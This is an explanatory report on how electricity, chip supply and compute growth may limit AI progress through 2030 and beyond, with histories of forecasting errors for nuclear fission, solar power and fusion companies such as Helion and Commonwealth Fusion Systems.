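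This was a jump for DeepSeek but not for the field as a whole, since OpenAI's full o1 model had scored 142.7 a month earlier and R1 was below the trend line for reasoning models. R1 was surprising partly because DeepSeek reproduced the step within about four months of o1-preview, with little extra compute, and then let anyone download the result. Such rapid copying may matter more for productivity than the record score, because it brings a new capability to many more firms.

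### The falling price of a fixed capability

A business with a particular job to do cares less about the best model than about the cheapest one that can do it well enough. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Qwen2-72B roughly matched GPT-4's score on the index 15 months later, with a seventh of the training compute. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored 141.1 in August 2025, close to the score of o1, which had been OpenAI's best model eight months earlier.

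Suppose an AI system can check a contract as well as a paralegal but costs $60 a contract, while the paralegal costs $20. If the cost of using AI for the same work falls threefold a year, the two will cost the same after one year. A sudden tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the AI's cost to $6 at once, so firms could switch a year earlier. If the AI initially cost $200 a contract, the same gain would let firms switch 2.1 years earlier.

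Reasoning models complicate this sum because the length of the answer can change. If a new model costs a tenth as much per word but writes ten times as many words to check each contract, the firm still pays $60. Each check may be more careful, but it may need as many chips and as much electricity as before.

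## Electricity and chips for AI data centers: limits to 2030 and possible breakthroughs after

Developers have so far met their growing need for chips and electricity by buying more of both, and forecasts that extend the trend in training compute assume they can keep doing so. Epoch AI tested that assumption in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). Training compute was then growing about 4x a year, which would lead to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI concluded that such runs would probably be feasible if a developer was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and that power would probably limit their size first, followed by chip production.

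| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words or images) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time per training step | Steps must follow one another, however many chips there are | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

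### How Epoch AI calculated the limits

For the power a 2030 run would need, Epoch AI started with Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs. Chips would become 4 times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would double efficiency again, and training would last 3 times as long. Together these divide the power by 24:

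**27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts**

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts. The longer run doesn't save any energy. It only spreads the same amount over more days.

To estimate the supply, Epoch AI assumed that US data centers had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and would grow 15% a year, to about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Internet services and other ordinary computing would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest developer had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run could use about 8 gigawatts, more than the 6 it would need.

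AI's share is very sensitive to the total under this method, because it is calculated as whatever is left over. The largest training run would have about 3 gigawatts if data centers grew 10% a year instead of 15%, and about 16 gigawatts if they grew 20%.

No single site was likely to supply 8 gigawatts, so Epoch AI also checked whether developers could split a training run between distant data centers. The sites have to exchange results after each step. This takes at least 110 milliseconds around an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber, which allows up to 240 million steps in 300 days. If each step processed 60 million tokens, that would be enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance was not the main obstacle.

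Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take the equivalent of almost 20 million H100 chips. Nvidia expected to ship at most 2 million H100s in 2024. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had plenty of capacity to make the processors, since that year's H100s needed only about 5% of one of its advanced production lines. The harder steps were making the fast memory that AI chips use and packaging it with the processor. Capacity for both was growing by 30% to 100% a year. At 60% growth a year, factories would make about 86 million chips between 2024 and 2030, and the later ones would be much faster than an H100. Epoch AI's central estimate was that chip production would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 4.5 times the size of the run it thought likely overall.

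The ranges for power and chips overlap, so the order in which they will become limits is a best guess. Epoch AI also deliberately assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

### What has happened since

That assumption now looks too cautious. Epoch AI later estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly New York State's peak demand. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its maximum power draw, then by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. Actual use is lower because chips don't all run at full power at once.

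According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If the same share applied to power, the country had about 22 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of that year, already most of the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI had projected for 2030. But the American Public Power Association, summarizing EPRI's 2025 white paper, puts US capacity in 2025 at only about 5 gigawatts. Part of the difference must come from method, because a few months of growth could not have raised capacity from 5 gigawatts to 22.

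Forecasts for 2030 have risen too. EPRI's paper expected more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States. Ostrovsky thinks demand could reach 100 gigawatts if the trend continues, while all of US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. The IEA forecasts that world electricity use will grow by 3.6% a year, which would make annual use about 5,500 terawatt-hours higher in 2030 than in 2025, an average of about 630 gigawatts. AI could therefore use a large share of the new supply, but less than half. The problem is getting enough power to particular places quickly.

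Chip supply has also grown fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that newly sold computing power was growing 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months, down from roughly 6x a year in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives an idea of the volumes. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom shipped AI chips for Google's TPU line equivalent to 2 million H100s, matching the highest forecast for Nvidia's H100 shipments in all of 2024.

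Individual sites have grown even faster. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3x a year). The record for power has doubled every ten months (2.3x a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The ratio of these rates implies that computing per watt improved about 1.4x a year, which matches Epoch AI's separate estimate for chips.

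The computing power of the largest site may not keep doubling every seven months. The largest site in November 2026 had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so the trend would give about 6 million in January 2028. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by then, according to Epoch AI. Unless another company builds a larger site, the largest will fall below the trend.

### Is power still the tightest limit?

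In December 2025, Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky's later guide explains that supply might keep up because companies that can afford the chips can also afford expensive ways of getting electricity. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

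Companies could also use the existing grid better. Utilities build enough capacity for the busiest hours, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their annual energy use by 0.25% during those peaks, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year. The Council on Foreign Relations article *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* cites a Duke University report that puts the near-term potential at roughly 100 gigawatts, with no new power plants or transmission upgrades. But Ostrovsky says data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

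Other researchers still consider electricity the main obstacle. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls it the most binding constraint on US computing capacity. The paper puts the most weight on "speed-to-power", or how fast a data center can get electricity. The magazine Works in Progress similarly argues that the country has enough energy, but that companies cannot connect new data centers and power plants fast enough. Grid operators first have to study how each project would affect the rest of the network. The median wait to connect a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

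Many companies now avoid the queue by generating power on site. Microsoft signed deals for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site capacity in the first part of 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Google plans to run 930 megawatts of gas turbines with no grid connection. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that on-site power will supply more than half of the data center capacity added each year by 2028.

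On-site power has its own delays, though. *The Great Power Up*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes gas turbines and engines as in even shorter supply than large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, reports that transformers now take four to five years to arrive, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom. Nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centers. Epoch AI found that Stargate, the $500 billion project led by OpenAI, should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029 but had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026.

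Local opposition could make the delays worse. The Carnegie Endowment lists it, along with permits and grid capacity, as a tightening constraint. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked near xAI's data center after the company installed turbines. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Ostrovsky notes that some analysts instead blame the grid operator's faulty demand forecasts.

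A shortage of electricity seems to have delayed many projects but not yet stopped the growth of AI computing. Companies probably wouldn't keep buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year if they couldn't run it. This evidence is indirect because sales figures include chips that are waiting for a finished building or a grid connection. The workarounds may also get harder as companies need more electricity. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that AI data centers worldwide could need over 130 gigawatts more by 2030, while forecasts show US generation growing by only 30 gigawatts.

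### What nearly free electricity would change

We can use Epoch AI's 2024 figures to estimate roughly how much a developer would save. An H100 costs about $30,000 and loses $9,000 of its value in the first year at the 30% annual rate of wear and obsolescence in *GATE*. Running it all year at 1,700 watts takes about 14,900 kilowatt-hours, which costs $1,300 at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centers typically pay. Electricity is therefore about 13% of the combined cost, and less once we add buildings, networks and staff.

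If electricity were free, the developer could use the savings to run about 14% more chips. Training compute has recently grown 5x a year, so that equals about one month of progress. Customers would notice little difference either. If checking a contract with AI costs $60, free electricity would lower the cost to about $52 at best, still far above the $20 a paralegal charges in the earlier example. For a short question to a free chatbot, which uses about 0.6 watt-hours by Ostrovsky's estimate, the saving would be about 0.005 cents. Ritchie's estimate for a typical query, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, is lower, at around 0.3 watt-hours.

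Power could become a larger share of the cost of computing. Epoch AI calculated that if developers paid for new gas plants with carbon capture, power would add about 20% to the cost of their chips. It expected this to reach 40% by 2030, because the same budget would then buy chips that need twice as much power. Computing per dollar was doubling every two years, and computing per watt every three. At Epoch AI's more recent rates (1.49x a year per dollar and 1.4x per watt), power would add about 29% instead. Even at 40%, free power would let developers buy only 1.4 times as much computing, equal to two and a half months of growth at 5x a year.

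Getting power sooner would be worth far more than getting it at a lower price. A one-gigawatt data center full of H100s would contain about $17.6 billion worth of chips. If the chips sat idle for a year, they would lose about $5.3 billion in value, while a year's electricity for them would cost about $760 million. The owner could therefore pay several times the normal price for power that arrived a year sooner and still gain financially. A new source of cheap energy, such as fusion, might do little for AI if each plant had to wait five years for a grid connection. A more expensive source that a company could install next to its data center within months would help more.

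Even if developers could get unlimited power immediately, chip supply would soon limit them. In Epoch AI's central estimates, chip production allows a training run 4.5 times as large as the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch expected overall. Training compute growing 4x a year would cover that difference in about 13 months. If TSMC devoted all its most advanced production to AI, the largest run could reach between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but makers of phones and other computers would have to go without those chips.

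### How far chip efficiency could go

Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of AI chips improved by about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, efficiency improves 3.4-fold in five years and tenfold in a little over nine. At the more recent rate of 40% a year, it improves 5.4-fold in five years.

Some gains in computing speed come in steps, as when AI training switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Computers store numbers as strings of bits, and a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values while an 8-bit number can take only 256. The coarser numbers often work well enough for training, and an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. That doubling equals nearly three years of progress at 1.28x a year. But designers can halve 8 bits only three times before reaching a single bit. If every halving doubled the speed, the total further gain would be eightfold,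 and rounding errors may spoil the training well before then.

The physical limit on chips' energy efficiency is much further away. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, not counting cooling. Even if each operation erased 10,000 bits, the chip would use about 24,000 times the minimum. Closing that gap would take about 40 years if efficiency improved 1.28x a year.

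Ordinary transistors will stop becoming more energy-efficient before they reach Landauer's limit, because their signals have to be strong enough to stand out from random electrical noise, and charging the wires between them also takes energy. If their efficiency can still improve by a factor of 100, they would get there in about 19 years at 1.28x a year, or 14 years at 1.4x. A forecaster looking 20 years ahead therefore cannot assume that the present trend will last.

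Three other kinds of hardware might get past these limits. Optical computers use light instead of electric current, which could save energy when moving data, though converting between light and electricity uses up some of the savings. Analog computers represent numbers as continuous voltages or currents and can multiply them inside the memory, but noise limits their precision. Reversible computers avoid erasing information, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to them, but they save the most energy when they run slowly, so a company would need more of them to do the same work in the same time. Frontier developers still rely on digital chips such as Nvidia's and Google's, and success in a laboratory would not show that factories could make millions of replacements cheaply.

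A far more efficient chip would also cut a data center's total power use by a smaller percentage than it cuts its own, because the main AI chips use only about 40% of the power, according to Epoch AI. If they used none and everything else stayed the same, the same power supply could support only 1.67 times as much computing. In practice the gain would be larger, because more efficient chips need less cooling, but servers and networks would still need electricity.

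A new chip's price matters as much as its efficiency. Suppose a chip uses a tenth of the power per operation but costs just as much to buy per operation. A developer short of power could run far more of these chips if it could afford them, but one short of money would save only on electricity, enough to buy about 13% more computing. For a large jump in AI, new hardware would have to be both cheaper and more efficient per operation, and factories would have to make it in large numbers.

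If they could, the new chips would spread quickly. When computing capacity grows 2.5x a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old. Old chips would hardly delay better ones, unlike the old factory buildings that delayed electric motors for decades. If growth slowed to 1.5x a year, only a third of capacity would be that new, so a breakthrough in the 2030s might spread more slowly than one today.

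Chips can also improve at a particular job by more than a count of their operations shows. Epoch AI found that in the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6x, while the number of 8-bit operations the world's chips could perform grew only 2.6x.

### What slower growth in compute would do to AI

Growth in compute may slow well before any new hardware arrives. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could grow faster than the total supply. OpenAI's compute spending is rising about 3x a year and Anthropic's about 4x. If a company's spending triples each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, its compute grows about 4.5x a year. If all three companies grew that fast while world supply grew 2.5x a year, they would need all of the world's AI compute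 in a little over two years, around the end of 2027. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled how such a slowdown might affect time horizons. In their model, more compute lets developers train larger models and run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. New ideas get harder to find, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing.

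Between 2019 and 2025, both compute and time horizons grew exponentially at steady rates. In the model this means that their growth rates stay in proportion:

**growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute**

Here c is a constant, and for OpenAI's models it was close to 1. If compute doubles half as often, time horizons also double half as often, for example every fourteen months instead of every seven.

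Whitfill and colleagues based their estimate of future growth on OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At an 80% success rate, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the trend suggests.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen after four more doublings. A milestone six doublings away then arrives 14 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 28 months late. AI will take longer to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks than to reach 50%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more.

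Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was roughly the same in both families. The gain seemed to shrink somewhat for the largest models. If so, the delays would be longer, and a one-week time horizon would come seven years late instead of two. Accounting for human researchers' contribution makes less difference, since halving compute growth would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%.

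Recent results raise doubts about the model's dates and perhaps about the constant c. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months, but time horizons have doubled much faster since 2024, while training compute has grown at about the same rate as before. Unless developers' total research compute also sped up, reasoning models must have increased the gain from each doubling of compute. That could happen again, or the effect could wear off. The OpenAI forecasts are also from September 2025, and Epoch AI's figures for late 2026 show no slowdown in spending yet.

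In the same model, if a new chip suddenly gave a developer ten times as much compute, the first AI models trained on it would have time horizons about 2.8 times as long. The extra compute would then allow more experiments to improve the algorithms, and the total gain would gradually approach tenfold. A tenfold gain equals about 23 months of progress if time horizons double every seven months, or almost four years if the doubling time slows to fourteen months.

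These results depend on the assumption that compute for experiments, not research labor, limits how fast algorithms improve. Under that assumption, adding AI researchers without adding chips would not speed up progress, so a software intelligence explosion is impossible. If AI systems could find better algorithms with few extra experiments, progress could speed up even while growth in chips and power slowed.

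## Nuclear fission, solar and fusion: three forecasts of cheap energy

A new source of electricity could relieve a power shortage, and physicists have found one before. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which releases energy by splitting atoms (fission). Fifteen years later, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, reached full power. Early studies forecast that nuclear plants would compete with coal and oil because their fuel would cost almost nothing (Gielecki and Hewlett 1994, *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*).

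### Fission: cheap fuel, expensive plants

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Some defenders of nuclear power later claimed he meant fusion, which releases energy by joining atoms. A historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers, according to the commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. Days after the speech, Strauss repeated the prediction when reporters asked him about fission, and in 1955 he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

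The power industry did not believe him. The president of one Ohio utility called the idea a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, as a simplified version of the formula in Liu's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power* makes clear:

**cost per kilowatt-hour = (construction cost × yearly charge) / hours of output a year + running costs**

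The yearly charge is the share of the construction cost that the owner has to earn back each year, including interest. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $15,000 per kilowatt to build. With a yearly charge of 8% and output 90% of the time (7,884 hours), construction alone adds 15 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, while data centers typically pay 8.7 cents in total. Even with free fuel and no other running costs, construction would have to cost less than about $8,600 per kilowatt to match that price.

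American utilities kept underestimating construction costs. Gielecki and Hewlett give averages for 75 plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and without interest:

| Construction began | First estimate | Estimate at 90% complete | Final cost | Final cost / first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 583 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 877 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,105 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
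| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,773 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,160 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 1,937 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities raised their estimates, but costs rose faster. The first estimate for plants begun in 1974–75 was still slightly below the final cost of plants begun eight years earlier. Companies had moved to very large reactors before they had much experience with small ones, and most of the large reactors had custom designs, so companies learned little from one plant that they could use on the next. New safety rules after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 forced expensive changes, although Liu points out that costs were already rising before the accident.

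Forecasts of nuclear capacity were even further off. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts by 2000. In 1994 the country had 99 gigawatts, and no reactor ordered after 1973 had been finished. In 1979 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, published several scenarios for 2000. One reached 340 gigawatts. In another, the government immediately stopped issuing construction permits and utilities completed only the plants that already had them. Even that scenario reached 152 gigawatts, because it did not allow for utilities abandoning plants they had permits to build.

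Part of the problem was that forecasters extrapolated past growth in demand. US electricity demand grew 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, and at that rate it would have reached nearly five times its 1973 level by 1993. Instead it grew 2.9% a year, to about 1.8 times that level, so utilities needed far fewer new plants of any kind.

Researchers still argue about whether fission had to become expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, which found that the United States was an outlier. In South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the plants, costs fell steadily. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the study used selective data and left out interest. Interest matters more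 the longer a plant takes to build. At 7% a year, with spending spread evenly, it adds about 15% to the cost of a five-year project and 49% to that of a twelve-year one.

Costs have also fallen in China. Liu attributes this mainly to Chinese suppliers and workers replacing foreign ones, and finds little evidence that repetition alone lowered builders' costs. He compiled his figures from news reports and official filings because audited data hardly exist anywhere. The Korean and Chinese records suggest that the American cost increases were avoidable, but neither country has come close to making nuclear power too cheap to meter.

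### Solar: forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power and underestimated how fast its cost would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year.

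| Annual fall in cost | Where it comes from | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Average projection | 77 |
| 6% | Faster than every projection | 54 |
| 10% | Solar's long-run trend | 35 |
| 15% | Actual fall | 20 |

A forecast that extended the long-run trend, a fall in cost of about 10% a year, would also have been too cautious, but much less so. The comparison is rough because the long-run figure describes the cost of solar electricity, while the others describe the cost of building systems. By AI Impacts' method, solar in 2020 was about 52 years ahead of the average projection but only about five years ahead of its own trend, so it looked like a breakthrough mostly to people who had expected costs to fall very little.

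The modeling teams called their results projections rather than forecasts. Many of their models also set a minimum cost for solar and limited how fast companies could install it. Without the installation limits, a model may show solar plants being built impossibly fast once they become the cheapest option. But Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the cost minimums, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

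Forecasts of deployment were also too low. The energy supplied by solar panels grew an average of 44% a year for thirty years, and Way and colleagues say that both the climate models and the IEA's projections systematically underestimated this growth. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has a better record, but pv magazine reports that its annual solar forecasts since 2011 have still been about 10% lower, on average, than what companies installed. The magazine also describes a review of 40 studies of clean-energy costs, in which a few studies tracked the fall in prices for large solar plants from 2020 to 2022 but none predicted the steep drop that followed.

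### Extrapolation against expert judgment

There are two common ways to extrapolate a technology's cost. A generalized version of Moore's law assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles:

**cost = cost of the first unit × (total units produced)⁻ᵇ**

The larger b is, the faster cost falls. Suppose cost falls 20% each time total production doubles. If total production grows 44% a year, it doubles every 1.9 years and the cost falls 11% a year. If that growth slows to 10% a year, the cost falls only 3% a year. As long as production grows at a steady rate, the two laws give the same forecast, so it is hard to tell from past data which one is right.

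Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law predicted costs best. Way and colleagues describe a larger test of the method they use. Researchers made forecasts for 50 technologies from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared about 6,000 of these forecasts with what happened up to 20 years later. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted, so forecasters can use it to give a realistic range as well as a best guess.

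Unlike the two earlier tests, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared the method with human experts. The researchers took experts' cost estimates for six energy technologies from surveys, made their own forecasts from the same period with four versions of the two laws, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The extrapolations' ranges, meant to contain the true cost nine times in ten, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The extrapolations' middle estimates were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from CMCC, one of the institutes involved.

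Experts on wind power made a similar error. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that in 2020 they expected future costs to be about 50% lower than experts had predicted five years earlier. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident.

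This is strong evidence for trend extrapolation, because researchers scored thousands of forecasts against real outcomes instead of picking out a famous success. But the comparison with experts covered only six technologies over at most ten years, and the same policies and markets affected several of them, so they aren't six independent tests. Both methods also predicted costs that were too high in five of the six cases. Extrapolation missed part of the acceleration, though less of it than the experts did.

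It also needs a record of past costs to extrapolate. Way and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant, and only a few have fallen steadily for decades. A forecaster in 1975 could have seen from fission's record that it was not one of them. Fusion has no commercial record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for such cases. Experts rate how complex a new technology is and how much builders must customize it, and researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. When other researchers tried this on solar and wind, the predicted ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. A fusion plant is large and complicated, so by this method its cost would probably fall more slowly than that of solar panels.

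### Three meanings of success in fusion

Physicists measure scientific gain as

**Q = energy released by fusion / energy that heats the fuel**

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a US government laser laboratory in California, put 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a target holding a fuel capsule, and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. This gave a Q of about 1.5 and was the first time a laboratory had passed 1. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, about 100 times what the fusion reaction released, and the facility had no equipment to turn the heat into electricity.

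The next milestone is whole-plant net electricity, when a plant generates more electricity than it uses. Suppose its heating system turns half of the electricity it draws into heat in the fuel, and its generator turns 40% of all the heat back into electricity. For each unit of heat put in, the plant uses 2 units of electricity and fusion adds Q units of heat, so the plant generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) units of electricity. It therefore breaks even at Q = 4, though pumps, magnets and cooling raise that figure. With the National Ignition Facility's very inefficient lasers, the same calculation gives a break-even Q of about 365.

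A commercial plant must also run reliably for years and sell its electricity for enough to repay what it cost to build. In December 2022, the head of the laboratory that runs the facility said that a few decades of research could put scientists in a position to build a power plant, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*.

### Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems

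Helion Energy, a company near Seattle, promised fusion power much sooner. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant that would come online by 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after a year. Most designs would use the heat of fusion to make steam, but Helion plans to draw electricity directly from the magnetic effects of the expanding fuel, which could waste less energy.

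The company has since become less definite. In September 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that Helion had removed from its website a prediction that the plant, named Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now promised only undefined "initial operations" that year. A Helion executive had already ruled out full power in 2028. She said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether that includes delivering any electricity. Helion's chief executive has said the company must pay Microsoft penalties if it fails, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*. By November, Helion was aiming for full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company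 Wants* (2026).

The scheduled date for full power has slipped by only about a year, but the progress of Helion's prototype, Polaris, is more worrying. Helion once expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity as early as 2024. It now aims only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using far more power than it makes. Polaris reached 150 million degrees Celsius in January 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*, but Helion says a commercial plant needs 250 to 300 million. As of April 2026, no fusion device had produced more electricity than it consumed.

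Two physicists questioned the design itself in papers published in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner doubted that the fuel's atomic nuclei could stay much hotter than its electrons, as Helion's plan requires. Helion replies that it can recover electricity before the nuclei cool, and more efficiently than older estimates assume. Investors have kept funding Helion, which announced a week after Neuhauser's report that its latest funding round had grown to $500 million, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*.

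Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, is building SPARC, a doughnut-shaped magnetic machine meant to show a Q above 1. It plans to follow SPARC with ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia. In 2025 the company expected SPARC to reach that goal in 2027 and ARC to deliver power in the early 2030s. SPARC will not generate electricity, so ARC would be the company's first attempt at both net electricity and commercial power.

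### How much fusion could add in 10 or 20 years

Matching the 30 gigawatts of AI capacity that existed at the end of 2025 would take 75 plants the size of ARC, or 600 the size of Orion. If the plants produced 70% of their maximum output over a year, about the same share as American reactors in 1992, it would take 107 plants the size of ARC.

American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. At that rate, ordering 75 would take just over three years. But the utilities later canceled many of those orders. The number of working reactors rose by an average of four a year, from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991. At that pace, adding 75 would take almost 19 years.

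World fission capacity rose from 0.007 gigawatts in 1955 to 7 in 1965, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, which expected about 92 gigawatts in 1975. The table compares this growth with a scenario in which fusion starts with a single 400-megawatt plant and then grows as fast as solar or wind power did.

| Growth after the first plant | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time to reach 30 GW |
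|---|---|---|---|
| Like fission from 1955 | 7 GW | 92 GW | About 16 years |
| Like solar (44% a year) | 15 GW | 590 GW | About 12 years |
| Like wind (23% a year) | 3 GW | 25 GW | About 21 years |

If ARC opens in 2032 and fusion then grows as fast as fission did, it would reach 30 gigawatts in about 2048. At solar's pace, it would reach that level in 2044. AI will probably need several times that much power by then. Even 92 gigawatts would be less than 3% of the world's average electricity use in 2025.

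Fusion could spread faster than fission did. AI companies have plenty of money and urgently need power, and in 2023 the US nuclear regulator decided to regulate fusion separately from fission, which supporters expect to shorten approvals. Small plants like Orion would also give builders more practice per gigawatt. But solar's growth rate seems too optimistic for fusion, because factories can make millions of identical solar panels, while a first fusion plant is far more complicated and may need years of repairs and redesign before anyone orders a second.

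### Solar power in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the grid by putting data centers in orbit, where solar panels get almost constant sunlight. *From Sputnik to Starship* uses Wright's law to forecast that the cost of launching a kilogram will fall from about $3,800 today to $1,600 by 2030 and $300 in 2040 if the weight launched keeps growing at its recent pace.

If an orbital data center weighed 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it used, including panels, chips and the radiators that shed heat, launching it would cost $38,000 per kilowatt today and $3,000 in 2040. Electricity for a data center on the ground costs about $760 per kilowatt each year, so a launch today would cost as much as 50 years of electricity, and a launch in 2040 as much as four years. The satellites would cost extra, and technicians could not easily repair them. Even in 2040, cheaper energy would be a weak reason to go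 to orbit, though avoiding a five-year wait for a grid connection might be a better one.

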